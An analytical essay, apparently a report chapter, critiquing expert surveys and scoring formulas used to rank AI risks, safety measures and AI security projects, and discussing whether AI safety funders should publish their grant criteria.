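Murray and colleagues plan something similar to the third type. They want to register predictions in advance for experiments that compare how well people perform cyber tasks with and without AI. These experiments would test estimates of the risk, and a trial of a safeguard could test estimates of how well a measure works. Both would cover only short-term effects under controlled conditions. An expert who predicts those effects well could still misjudge what happens when determined attackers have five years to adapt.

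With evidence this indirect, it is sensible to use equal weights by default for long-run effects, then repeat the calculation with performance weights. If A ranks first both times, the team doesn't need to decide which experts to trust more. If the results differ, as in the three-expert example, the team can look up the reasons behind the 70% and the 95% and ask what evidence would change either expert's mind.

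## What have expert surveys on AI risks and safety measures found?

Two early surveys asked experts whether they agreed with a list of safety measures, and a larger study in 2026 asked how severe various risks are. Few studies have asked experts how much a measure would change a given risk, which is the estimate a team needs to score that measure for risk reduction.

### Fifty statements about AI labs

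*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of experts on what "AGI labs" should do. AGI labs are companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The survey ran in April and May 2023, and 51 of the 92 people invited from AI companies, universities and civil society replied.

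The survey asked respondents how much they agreed with 50 statements about practices labs should adopt, such as having outsiders audit their models. Respondents rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) or answered "I don't know". The researchers averaged the scores for each statement, leaving out the "I don't know" answers.

On average, the experts agreed with each of the 50 statements. The mean score across the list was 1.39, and an average of 85.2% of respondents supported each practice, while only 4.6% opposed it. Assessing risks before release and testing models for dangerous capabilities scored highest, at 1.9 each. Third-party audits, safety restrictions on how people use models, and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) each scored 1.8. Telling other labs before releasing a powerful model scored lowest, at 0.4.

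These results can separate popular practices from less popular ones, but they can't rank the most popular ones. The scale stops at 2, so the top scores are close together. With 51 respondents, a practice's average score falls by about 0.1 if five people choose "somewhat agree" instead of "strongly agree".

Differences in wording and familiarity also affect the order. The statement about offering models only through a controlled interface said that labs should "consider" this, while the others said that labs should act. For enterprise risk management, a company-wide system for handling risks, 25.5% of respondents chose "I don't know", so its score of 1.0 comes from the three quarters who had an opinion. The researchers suspect that many of the rest didn't know what the term meant. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, which is about 13 seconds per statement for someone who answered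 all 50.

Respondents from the labs were the most supportive, with an average of 1.54, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia. The difference is statistically significant, but the test appears to treat each person's dozens of ratings as independent, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. Lab staff were less supportive of some practices that would constrain them. They averaged 1.4 for pausing development when a model shows dangerous capabilities, compared with 1.9 for everyone else, and 0.5 for notifying a government before release, compared with 1.5 among academics. But they were more willing than the others to let rival labs scrutinize their work. None of these differences on single statements was statistically significant, and there were only 25 lab respondents and 13 academics.

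The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, later commissioned two reviews of the survey. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that both evaluators rated the paper highly and thought it valuable. The forum post *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety* describes their criticisms. The first evaluator asked whether the sample leaned towards people who already shared the field's priorities, and thought that the answers showed agreement in principle but did not reflect the trade-offs of real governance. The second pointed out that some statements came from the labs' own practices, so the labs were partly endorsing what they already did, which could help explain the high scores.

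The version of *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety* posted on the site LessWrong also objects to the paper's conclusion that labs need to improve their risk management. Schuett and colleagues asked respondents what labs should do, so the survey can't show what labs were failing to do. They had also looked for public information about current practice, and the conclusion depends on that search as much as on the survey.

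Schuett and colleagues accept that abstract wording probably raised agreement, but call this "a feature, not a bug" because others can work out the details of practices that have broad support. This is a fair defence of the survey as a first step towards common standards. They also suggest that American regulators and legislators could use the findings to prioritize policies, but the survey is of little use for that because respondents could agree with every practice and never had to choose between them.

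### Twenty-seven measures against four risks

A year later, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked whether measures would work. They approached 303 specialists, of whom 76 completed the survey in August 2024. The experts considered 27 measures against four risks taken from the EU's AI Act:

- disruption of critical sectors, for example through cyberattacks
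- harm to democratic processes
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and other serious threats to public health
- harmful bias and discrimination

For each measure and each risk, the experts said how much they agreed that the measure "would effectively reduce" the risk if the providers of large AI models adopted it. They had to assume that the law required the measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator oversaw it. They could also answer "I don't know" or "not feasible". In a separate question, they picked the combination of ten measures that they thought would reduce the risks most.

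For each measure, the researchers reported the share of experts who agreed and the share who put it in their ten. They recommend eight measures based on both figures. The table shows the lowest and highest agreement for each of the eight across the four risks.

| Measure | Lowest agreement | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70% | 91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70% | 86% |
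| Whistleblower protections | 66% | 75% |
| Outside assessment of a company's testing | 63% | 83% |
| Third-party audits before release | 62% | 87% |
| Risk committees, risk officers and internal audit | 59% | 79% |
| Risk limits that trigger a halt | 51% | 78% |
| Filtering what goes into and comes out of models | 51% | 84% |

Uuk and colleagues single out incident reporting, third-party audits and risk assessments because each had over 60% agreement for every risk and appeared in over 40% of the experts' combinations. But by their figures, whistleblower protections and outside assessment of testing also had over 60% agreement for every risk.

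The order also depends on which figure a reader uses. Whistleblower protections rank third of the eight measures by lowest agreement and last by highest agreement. Audits rank fifth by lowest agreement and second by highest, but almost two thirds of experts included them in their combinations, more than any other measure. A regulator who wants a measure that helps with every risk would use the first column, while one concerned with a single risk would need the figure for that risk.

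An earlier pilot suggests that the panel and the scale matter too. In June 2024, 15 people attending a conference of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre in California, rated 37 measures. Their top-rated measure was risk limits that trigger a halt, although its minimum agreement was among the lowest of the eight in the main survey. A majority of the pilot group did not rate any measure "extremely effective". The pilot differed from the main survey in its participants, list of measures and scale, so the comparison can't show which of these changed the results.

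The paper's published list describes "sharing safety cases" and "transparent governance structures" in exactly the same words, as telling a regulator how a company makes its most important decisions. This looks like a copying error, because a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. If the experts saw these descriptions, any difference between their ratings of the two measures came from the names or from chance.

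Both surveys are now mainly of historical interest. Uuk and colleagues' experts judged measures for models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and Schuett and colleagues' respondents answered within weeks of GPT-4's release. An expert whose general views had not changed might rate a particular test or filter differently for a much more capable system.

### Why agreement does not show what to fund first

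Uuk and colleagues warn against reading agreement that a measure would work as support for adopting it, because the survey did not fully cover costs or side effects. The word "effectively" is also imprecise, so an expert who expects a measure to cut a risk by 2% and one who expects a 50% cut can both choose "strongly agree".

Suppose 100 experts consider two measures, X and Y. All of them think X would cut a risk by 2% and count that as effective. Sixty think Y would cut the risk by 40%, and the other forty think it would do nothing. X costs $1 million and Y costs $30 million.

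| What the funder looks at | X | Y | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of experts who call it effective | 100% | 60% | X |
| Average cut in risk | 2% | 24% | Y |
| Average cut per $1 million | 2 points | 0.8 points | X |
| Cut per extra $1 million, if companies already do X | 0 points | 0.8 points | Y |

The first place changes on every line, and the surveys provide only the first. (The last two lines assume that part of the money buys part of the effect, which may not be true of a law or an institution.)

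Uuk and colleagues observe that the highest-rated measures overlap with voluntary commitments that leading companies had already made. Experts may have rated these measures highly because they had seen them work, or because familiar ideas are easier to endorse. Either way, a funder would still need to find out what extra money would add.

Feasibility doesn't help much to separate the measures either, just as safety didn't help the family choose between equally safe cars. At most 9% of the experts called any one of the 27 measures infeasible. The question was also narrow, because "not feasible" meant only that the science or technology was too immature. Experts chose it instead of a rating on the agreement scale, so those who did could not also rate the measure's effect.

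The survey assumed a competent regulator, which removed most of the other obstacles from consideration. This makes sense for comparing measures at their best, but a funder has to work with the regulators that exist. If audits would work well only under a regulator with skilled staff, the best grant might be one to train them. The people who would have to carry out the measures also had little say, since only about six of the 76 respondents worked in industry.

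The question about combinations is closer to a real decision because it forced experts to leave measures out. But they could still keep ten of 27, and counting how often each one appeared doesn't show which were chosen together. Suppose half the experts want third-party audits, the other half want outside assessment of a company's own testing, and nobody wants both because they would catch the same faults. Each measure appears in 50% of the combinations, and a funder who reads down the list might pay for both.

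In its *Expert Survey: AI Reliability & Security Research Priorities* (2025), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, had 53 specialists rate 105 research areas for importance and tractability. The results are useful to someone funding scientists, but they don't show a regulator which duty to impose because they rank only areas of research.

### A ranking of 24 risks

The June 2026 Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, led from MIT and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 experts, many more than either survey of safety measures. It ranks risks rather than measures, and its main question was more demanding than rating agreement on a scale.

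For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the five years from late 2025. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy. They answered once for a future in which governments and organisations add no new AI-specific measures ("business as usual") and once for a future with "pragmatic mitigations". Experts rated only risks in their own areas of expertise, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

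The researchers averaged the experts' distributions and summarized each average in two ways. One is the probability of catastrophe. The other is mean severity, which numbers the levels from 1 to 5 and weights each by its probability. These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity | Probability of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
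| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

Competitive dynamics, a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, ties for the highest mean severity but ranks below power centralization in probability of catastrophe.

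For example, a risk that is certain to cause level 3 harm has a mean severity of 3, and so does a risk with a 50% chance of negligible harm (level 1) and a 50% chance of catastrophe (level 5). Mean severity treats the step from severe to catastrophic as no bigger than the step from negligible to minor, yet level 3 covers 1 to 99 deaths and level 5 starts at a million. Someone who mainly wants to prevent catastrophes should therefore use the probability of catastrophe.

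That choice would also change which risks make the top five. The estimated probability of catastrophe from AI misalignment was about 17% under business as usual, well above the 12.8% for false information, but misalignment isn't among the five risks with the highest mean severity. The intervals in the table overlap substantially, so even the order by probability is uncertain.

MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, a web page for exploring the results, lets readers switch between these summaries and sorts by catastrophe first. It misleadingly describes the figures as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic". The experts spread their points over all five levels, so 21.5% is the average probability of catastrophe they gave, and they may all have thought it unlikely.

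A third ranking came from a separate question, which let all 272 experts choose from the whole list up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5% and large-scale disinformation and influence with 22.1%. Competitive dynamics was not in the top five. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came 8th, although it ranked 20th by severity.

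Specialists in overreliance rated its severity, while the whole panel, including people who knew little about overreliance, chose the top concerns. Experts may also have been concerned about harms that the severity scale missed, such as a gradual loss of skills or friendships. A government deciding where harm would be worst should probably give more weight to the severity ratings, though the top concerns are better evidence of what worries the field as a whole.

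The definition of catastrophe also affects the results. One expert could have put points on "catastrophic" while thinking of a million deaths, and another while thinking of a $100 billion loss, about a thousandth of the world's yearly output. American government agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which would make the deaths at least 100 times as bad as the financial loss. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent. They also note that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, have produced probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

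The best-known finding from Saeri and colleagues' study is that 18 of the 24 risks each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If these 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates this way, because they did not ask for the combined probability and the risks are likely to be connected. For example, one cyberattack could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

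The experts also rated who was responsible for dealing with each risk. They gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and judged users and the wider public the most vulnerable. The responsibility ratings can help decide who should act, but not which measure they should choose.

### What the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario can't show

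The second scenario seems to offer some evidence about safety measures, because experts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe when they assumed governments and organisations would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The proportional reductions below are calculated from the study's published averages, which are rounded for the second scenario.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Proportional cut |
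|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

These cuts can't be attributed to any particular measure. Suppose one expert imagines compulsory audits and incident reporting, another imagines tighter control of computer chips, and both lower their probability from 20% to 10%. The average cut is 10 points, but nobody can tell how much of it came from audits. Audits might have contributed nothing if the first expert lowered their estimate only because of incident reporting.

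It is also hard to say which risk responds best to mitigation. The estimated probabilities of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities and from competitive dynamics both fall by about 10 percentage points, but the proportional cut is larger for competitive dynamics. Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the more probable catastrophes show larger falls, but say that their design can't distinguish between these explanations. Experts may think that these risks are easier to reduce, mitigation may already be under way, or a high probability may have more room to fall.

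The scenario suggests that the experts didn't expect modest efforts to be enough. Five of the 24 risks stayed above a 10% chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. None fell below 5%. The project's summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, refers to "many risks" that mitigation did not bring below 10%, but the paper lists only these five.

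Saeri and colleagues propose a separate Delphi study of how effective and tractable individual measures are. To value a measure, the researchers would have to ask experts for the probability of harm with and without it.

### Asking for the effect as a number

The Forecasting Research Institute used this kind of question in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 superforecasters, for the yearly probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The experts gave a separate probability for each of several situations, and the institute reported the median:

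- 0.3% as a baseline
- 1.5% if language models could give certain kinds of expert help, such as matching a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving
- 0.4% if models had those abilities but governments required screening of orders for synthetic DNA and companies protected their models better against misuse

On these figures, the two safeguards together would remove 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points that AI adds. Each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, so this would prevent at least 1,100 expected deaths a year. If the safeguards cost $100 million a year, that would be at most about $91,000 per death prevented. A finding such as "87% of experts agreed" can't be used to make this calculation.

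The headline figure still can't be used to rank the two safeguards, because it covers both. To rank them, a funder needs estimates for each one alone as well as for the pair. In an invented example, screening alone would lower the risk from 1.5% to 0.8%, safeguards on models alone would lower it to 1.0%, and both together would lower it to 0.4%. Screening ranks first because it would cut the risk by 0.7 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for safeguards on models. But the value of safeguards on models depends on what has already been done, since they would cut the risk by only 0.4 points once screening is in place.

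The way analysts combine the answers can also distort the estimate of a measure's effect. Suppose three experts put a risk at 1%, 2% and 9% without a safeguard, and at 0.9%, 1.9% and 1% with it. The median falls by one percentage point, from 2% to 1%, even though two of the three experts expect a cut of only 0.1 points. A study should therefore calculate the difference for each expert before combining the answers, and report how much the differences vary.

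SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, takes a more detailed approach in the cyber risk models that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025. A team could ask the experts who estimate each step of an attack to repeat their estimates assuming a given safeguard is in place. The model would then estimate the losses prevented, and critics could see whether that estimate depended on deterring attackers, stopping attempts or limiting the damage.

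This works best for measures that act directly on one of the steps. A filter that blocks requests for malware should lower the success rate, and a trial could test by how much. Whistleblower protections are harder to model, because they work by exposing problems that someone else has to fix. A team that ranked only the measures its model could handle might leave out whistleblower protections for the same bad reason that teams drop criteria they can't measure.

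Asking for numbers also takes far more time. Schuett and colleagues' respondents typically took minutes to assess 50 practices, while one of Murray and colleagues' risk models can take an expert weeks. A funder could use an agreement survey to screen a long list, then pay for numerical estimates of the few measures that remain. The shortlist could include some measures that divide the experts, because a measure with less support can reduce risk more. In the invented example above, only 60% of the experts supported Y, but it would have cut the risk twelve times as much as X.

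Because a probability of 0.4% refers to a stated event, critics can compare it with past epidemics, other experts' estimates and the result of a trial. They can't do this with a rating of 1.8 on a scale of agreement. The probability is still an opinion, though, and it could be further from the truth than a vague rating.

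## How much did the scoring formula decide in the 2026 AI security ranking?

Gekker and colleagues' *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, ranks projects for securing AI systems by importance and again by cost-effectiveness. Experts rated importance from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these ratings before averaging them, which produced scores such as 46.89. That conversion determined which project ranked first for importance. The cost-effectiveness ranking depends mostly on the estimates of effort and existing work. Readers can check both claims because the appendices give the formula and the scores for 20 projects, which is more than most rankings in this field provide.

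### How the researchers built the two lists

Researchers from Irregular, an AI security company, and the research institute RAND first interviewed five of the 30 experts they had invited and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen experts then attended a workshop: seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They suggested more projects, and the researchers had 68 after removing duplicates. Each expert rated the projects' importance independently, with the option to skip some, then discussed the reasons in a small group.

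Seven other experts scored how much effort each project would take, counting organisational complexity and coordination as well as money. Two researchers then searched public sources from about the past five years for existing efforts. They counted only work aimed specifically at a project and large enough to make substantial progress on it, so student projects and hackathon demonstrations didn't qualify. The formula combines the three inputs:

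cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The "+ 1" stands for the new project. A project with an importance of 30 and an effort of 2 scores 15 if nobody else is working on it, 7.5 if there is one existing effort and 3 if there are four. Gekker and colleagues had no information on how much each effort contributes, so they divided the value equally. This is a crude version of neglectedness, because a second team adds nothing if the first has already solved the problem, and a fifth may add as much as the first if there is plenty of work for everyone.

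In a February 2025 talk, *The AI Security Landscape*, Lahav and Nevo described a project called North Star, which seems to be an earlier stage of the same work. They said that estimating what strong security would cost AI companies and setting red lines for AI systems' ability to carry out cyberattacks had repeatedly come up as priorities. The cost estimate isn't among the 18 areas in the final paper. Because the paper gives scores for only 20 of the 68 projects, readers can't tell whether the experts rated the cost estimate poorly or never saw it.

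### Why a 5 counts as much as ten 4s

The researchers replaced the ratings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them. An invented example with ten experts shows how much this can matter.

| Project | Ratings | Average rating | Average after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | seven 4s, three 5s | 4.3 | 37 |
| Q | five 5s, five 2s | 3.5 | 50 |

Every expert considers P important, while half of them see no value in Q, yet Q wins by a wide margin after the conversion.

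Converting the ratings in some way makes sense. Ranking by value per unit of cost needs a true zero, which a scale from 1 to 5 lacks. A project rated 2 would look half as valuable as one rated 4 even if a 2 meant useless. The best projects may also be far more than five times as valuable as the weakest. If a 5 means ten times the value of a 4, the converted average estimates a project's expected value, and Q is the better choice. Measure Y in the previous section beat X for the same reason, although fewer experts called it effective.

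But the experts only picked a category, and nobody asked them how many times as valuable one project was as another. An expert who hesitated between 4 and 5 probably didn't think they were choosing between 10 and 100. Gekker and colleagues say that the new values come directly from the wording of the scoring guide, but the appendix doesn't quote the guide, so readers can't judge whether someone who chose 5 meant "ten times a 4".

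The researchers point out that the step from 4 to 5 takes up about 82% of the converted scale. They say this makes disagreement hard to measure, so their tables show it as shades of colour. They also list as a limitation that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings.

The scoring formula also tends to favour projects that divide the experts, because a 5 adds far more to the average than a 2 takes away. On the original scale, ratings for the top project, the national deterrence strategy, had a standard deviation of 1.12, against an average of 0.89 across all 68 projects. But confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect a model and its data while they are in use, came fourth with a standard deviation of 0.52, the lowest of the 20 projects with published figures.

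### Working back to the original ratings

Gekker and colleagues did not publish individual ratings, but the averages are precise enough to infer many of them. Deterrence scored 46.89. With 14 raters or fewer, only a panel of nine could produce that score, from a total of 422 (422 ÷ 9 = 46.89). Nine ratings can total 422 only if there are four 5s (400 points), two 4s (20), two 3s (2) and one 2 (0). These ratings also reproduce both published standard deviations, and they average 4.0 on the original scale (36 ÷ 9).

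Confidential computing's score of 42.73 fits four ratings of 5 and seven of 4, an average of about 4.4. So everyone who rated it seems to have given it at least a 4, but it finished behind a project that three of nine experts rated 3 or lower.

The same method works for the rest of the ten highest-scoring projects. The last two columns are inferences and don't appear in the paper.

| Project | Published importance | Share of raters giving a 5 | Average rating |
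|---|---|---|---|
| National deterrence strategy | 46.89 | 44% | 4.00 |
| Government sharing of threat intelligence with AI labs | 46.75 | 42% | 4.33 |
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 | 42% | 4.25 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 36% | 4.36 |
| Using AI to write more secure code | 41.00 | 36% | 4.09 |
| Public-private partnerships | 38.50 | 33% | 4.17 |
| Organisations for sharing information and incidents | 37.89 | 33% | 4.00 |
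| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 33% | 3.83 |
| Tamper-proof hardware for model weights | 35.54 | 31% | 4.00 |
| Provable limits on what an AI system can do | 35.20 | 30% | 4.10 |

For several projects, the standard deviation of the inferred ratings on the original scale differs from the published one by up to 0.05. Omitting one person's rating from that calculation removes the difference, which suggests that the researchers did so. Confidential computing has the highest average rating whether or not that rating is included.

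The published order matches the order of the third column, apart from ties. In effect, Gekker and colleagues ranked these projects by the share of experts who gave them the top mark. Ranking the ten by average rating would put confidential computing first and deterrence in a three-way tie for seventh.

The exact value of a 5 matters too. The next table keeps the other converted values and changes only that one.

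| Value of a 5 | Deterrence | Threat intelligence | Permission frameworks | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46.9 | 46.8 | 46.0 | 42.7 |
| 50 | 24.7 | 25.9 | 25.2 | 24.5 |
| 30 | 15.8 | 17.6 | 16.8 | 17.3 |

Deterrence ranks first only if a rating of 5 is worth more than 95 points. The researchers chose 100, probably because it continues the pattern of 1 and 10, and nothing suggests they were trying to favor one project. But no expert's rating was precise enough to distinguish 100 from 90, and at 90 threat intelligence sharing would have ranked first.

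A different conversion could also have changed which projects made the list. A project with two 5s and eight 4s would average 4.2, higher than most of the ten above, but its converted score would be 28, too low for the top ten. The paper doesn't give scores for the other 48 projects, so nobody outside the team can tell whether this happened.

### How close the top ten are

Only 0.14 points separate first place from second. The standard error for deterrence, which is roughly how far its average might move with a different group of similar experts, is about 17 points. That is more than the 11.7 points between first and tenth place. The standard error is only a guide here, because the workshop wasn't a random sample and many of the same people rated several projects, which could make comparisons between projects steadier than the separate averages.

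Changing a single rating could also reorder the ranking. If one expert had given deterrence a 4 instead of a 5, its score would have fallen to 36.9 and it would have ranked seventh. If one of the five experts who seem to have skipped deterrence had rated it 4, which is exactly its average rating, it would have dropped to third with a score of 43.2. If one of the seven experts who gave confidential computing a 4 had given it a 5, it would have ranked first with a score of 50.9.

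Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that small groups make the scores sensitive to individual judgements. The importance list is therefore better read as ten projects this panel considered important, in no reliable order.

### How effort and existing work decide cost-effectiveness

The paper doesn't list each project's effort score or number of existing efforts. But dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives the formula's denominator, which is effort multiplied by existing efforts plus one.

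| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Effort × (existing efforts + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open hub of security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 | about 4 |
| Auditing protocols | 36.83 | 1.74 | about 21 |
| Risk management framework for AI agents | 33.14 | 0.84 | about 39 |
| National deterrence strategy | 46.89 | 0.18 | about 260 |
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 | 0.03 | about 1,500 |
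| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 | about 2,000 |

(The last two figures are rough, because the paper rounds cost-effectiveness to two decimal places. The true figure for confidential computing could be anywhere from about 1,700 to 2,800.)

Across the 20 projects, importance varies about fivefold, while the formula's denominator varies more than 400-fold. The resource hub has the lowest importance but ranks first for cost-effectiveness. The 11 most cost-effective projects also have the 11 smallest denominators. Some of this pattern comes from how the researchers selected the projects, since an unimportant project could get into the published table only by being cheap and neglected, so the pattern may be weaker among all 68 projects.

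Unlike a weighted sum, this formula has no explicit weights, but its inputs still have unequal influence. An input's influence depends on the ratio of its highest value to its lowest. Doubling every effort score would halve every result without changing the ranking, but stretching the effort scale can reverse it. In an invented example, project R has an importance of 40 and an effort rating of 4, while project S has an importance of 10 and an effort rating of 2. Dividing importance by effort gives R a score of 10 and S a score of 5, so R ranks higher. If the team converts effort ratings of 1 to 5 into 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100, R's effort becomes 30 and S's becomes 3. S then ranks higher, with a score of 3.3 to R's 1.3.

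A ratio needs no weights if both of its inputs are real amounts, such as deaths prevented and dollars spent. If the inputs are ratings converted to numbers, whoever chooses the conversion also chooses how much each input counts, so readers need to see the scale for effort as well as the one for importance. Gekker and colleagues say that the effort scorers used a standard rubric, but the appendix gives neither the rubric nor the score range.

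The effort score probably wasn't a plain average of ratings from 1 to 5. The researchers say that existing efforts had the least influence of the three inputs. If that means the number of existing efforts varied less than the effort score did, then the effort score must differ by a factor of more than 20 between the resource hub and confidential computing, but ratings from 1 to 5 can differ by a factor of five at most. If the effort score did stay between 1 and 5, the researchers must have found more than 300 substantial existing efforts on confidential computing, which is hard to believe.

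*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), the study of 105 research areas mentioned in the previous section, used a clearer definition. Experts judged how far $10 million could lead to significant progress in each area. They may disagree about what counts as significant, but they were all considering the same sum of money.

Converting the importance ratings has an advantage in this second list, because importance would otherwise range only from about 2.8 to 4.4 across the 20 projects, and the order of the 11 most cost-effective would follow effort and existing work almost exactly. Anyone who rejects the conversion for distorting the first list should expect importance to matter even less in the second.

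The counts of existing efforts are uncertain too. Gekker and colleagues could count only public work, and they warn that they may have missed confidential projects in companies and governments. A missed effort changes the score most where the count is lowest. For example, if they found no existing effort like the resource hub but missed one, the hub's score is twice what it should be. The correct score would be about 1.15, which would rank the hub third, behind auditing protocols and specifications for elite red-teaming.

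### The project missing from the second list

By the published scores, only auditing protocols made both of the original top tens. The appendix also lists the risk management framework for AI agents in both, but the framework came 11th for importance, and the appendix's next paragraph gives that rank.

The lists in the main text are different again because the researchers merged three projects on sharing information into one area. Two of the three were among the ten most important, so merging them freed a place and the framework moved into the top ten. Information sharing and the framework therefore appear in both top tens in the main text.

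The top-ten tables list auditing protocols only under importance, even though their score of 1.74 was the second highest for cost-effectiveness. A note below the appendix's version of the cost-effectiveness table mentions the omission, and the main text still names assessment protocols among the most cost-effective opportunities. But a funder who looked only at the cost-effectiveness top ten would miss the one project that scored in the top ten on both measures. Auditing also has a stronger claim to a high rank than most projects, because its rank doesn't depend on a tiny estimate of effort or on importance alone.

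### Who had a stake in the results

Gekker and colleagues screened the people who wrote about each area for conflicts of interest, but the appendix describes no similar check on the people who scored the projects. Half of the scorers at the importance stage worked in industry. The researchers recruited through professional networks, which they acknowledge may have biased the sample. Irregular works with AI labs, companies and governments, so it could benefit if they spend more on some of the recommended areas. Researchers from Irregular and RAND reviewed all the chapters for accuracy, consistency and clarity, but the review was not independent because they had co-written some of the chapters.

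Telling readers about such interests may not change how they judge the work. John, Loewenstein and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts at a medical journal, reported in *Effect of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review* (2019). They showed some reviewers the authors' declared conflicts and withheld them from others. The reviewers did not take the declarations into account in their recommendations, according to UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don’t Affect Peer Review* (2019), probably because nobody had given them clear guidance on how to do so.

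Anyone could have recalculated the lists without the industry ratings if coded individual ratings had been published with each person's sector, as suggested earlier for expert panels. The workshop's rules allowed people to repeat what others said without naming them, so publishing coded ratings would probably have been acceptable, although some people might be identifiable in a panel of only 14.

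Readers can still use the published averages to find most of the problems described here. That is much harder for someone who sees only Irregular's announcement, *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, which presents the two top tens and links to the paper but leaves out the formula and the limitations.

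## Should funders of AI safety work publish their criteria and weights?

Outsiders could work out how the formula affected the AI security ranking because the researchers published the formula. Most funders of AI safety work publish less. Applicants can usually find a list of things the funder looks for, but not how much each one counts or how their own application scored. In June 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, who had led the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, argued that the field's large funders should write down their criteria, assign points to them and publish the result.

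Green-Lowe had a stake in this, because the funders he criticised had declined to support his group, which then stopped work for lack of money. He also wants them to move money from research to advocacy, the kind of work his group did. But he had relevant experience from five years of running yearly grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties.

### The case for a points table

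Those competitions awarded points according to a written rubric. A programme that moved people quickly into housing could get up to 8 points for supplying as many apartments as it had promised, 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance and 2 for helping them raise their incomes. Where the organisers couldn't count something, they described in detail what they wanted and averaged independent judges' ratings. Then they published the scores. Federal law required this procedure, but Green-Lowe says that people from churches, hospitals and private foundations also thought it normal.

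Green-Lowe thinks a rubric helps funders as much as it helps applicants. Grantmakers can still give a high score to a project because they like it, but they have to misstate whether it meets a written standard, and most people who work for charities would hate doing that. A rubric also gives critics something specific to criticize. Green-Lowe objects that one foundation, Ability Central, gives five times as many points for having people with disabilities in leadership as for a clear assessment of need, and he could make that objection only because the foundation had published its points.

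Green-Lowe would let grantmakers overrule the points total if they still believe it gives the wrong answer, provided they write down why. This addresses the fear that they would have to follow a formula mechanically, but it also lets back in some of the bias he wants to remove. A team could overrule the total whenever it disliked the result, so somebody would have to keep count of the exceptions.

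The comparison with homelessness is weaker than it looks, because a homelessness funder can award points for apartments, which are what it wants. A funder trying to prevent an AI catastrophe can't award points for catastrophes prevented, and has to count papers, meetings or new laws instead. Green-Lowe similarly argues that AI grantmakers learn so little from experience because the catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and they may find out too late to change anything. He takes this as a reason for more structure, but it is also a reason to doubt any points table, because nobody knows which features of an application predict success. Dawes's results favour adding up separate judgements, but all his studies had an outcome to predict.

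### What applicants get to see

Green-Lowe published his rejection letters, none of which contained a score or a benchmark. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) told him that his group's likely impact did not clear its "especially high bar" for lobbying organisations, which donors find harder to support for tax and other reasons. It praised the group's policy ideas but doubted its "political aptitudes". Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, wrote that it had found more promising opportunities than its donors could pay for. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, sent a form letter.

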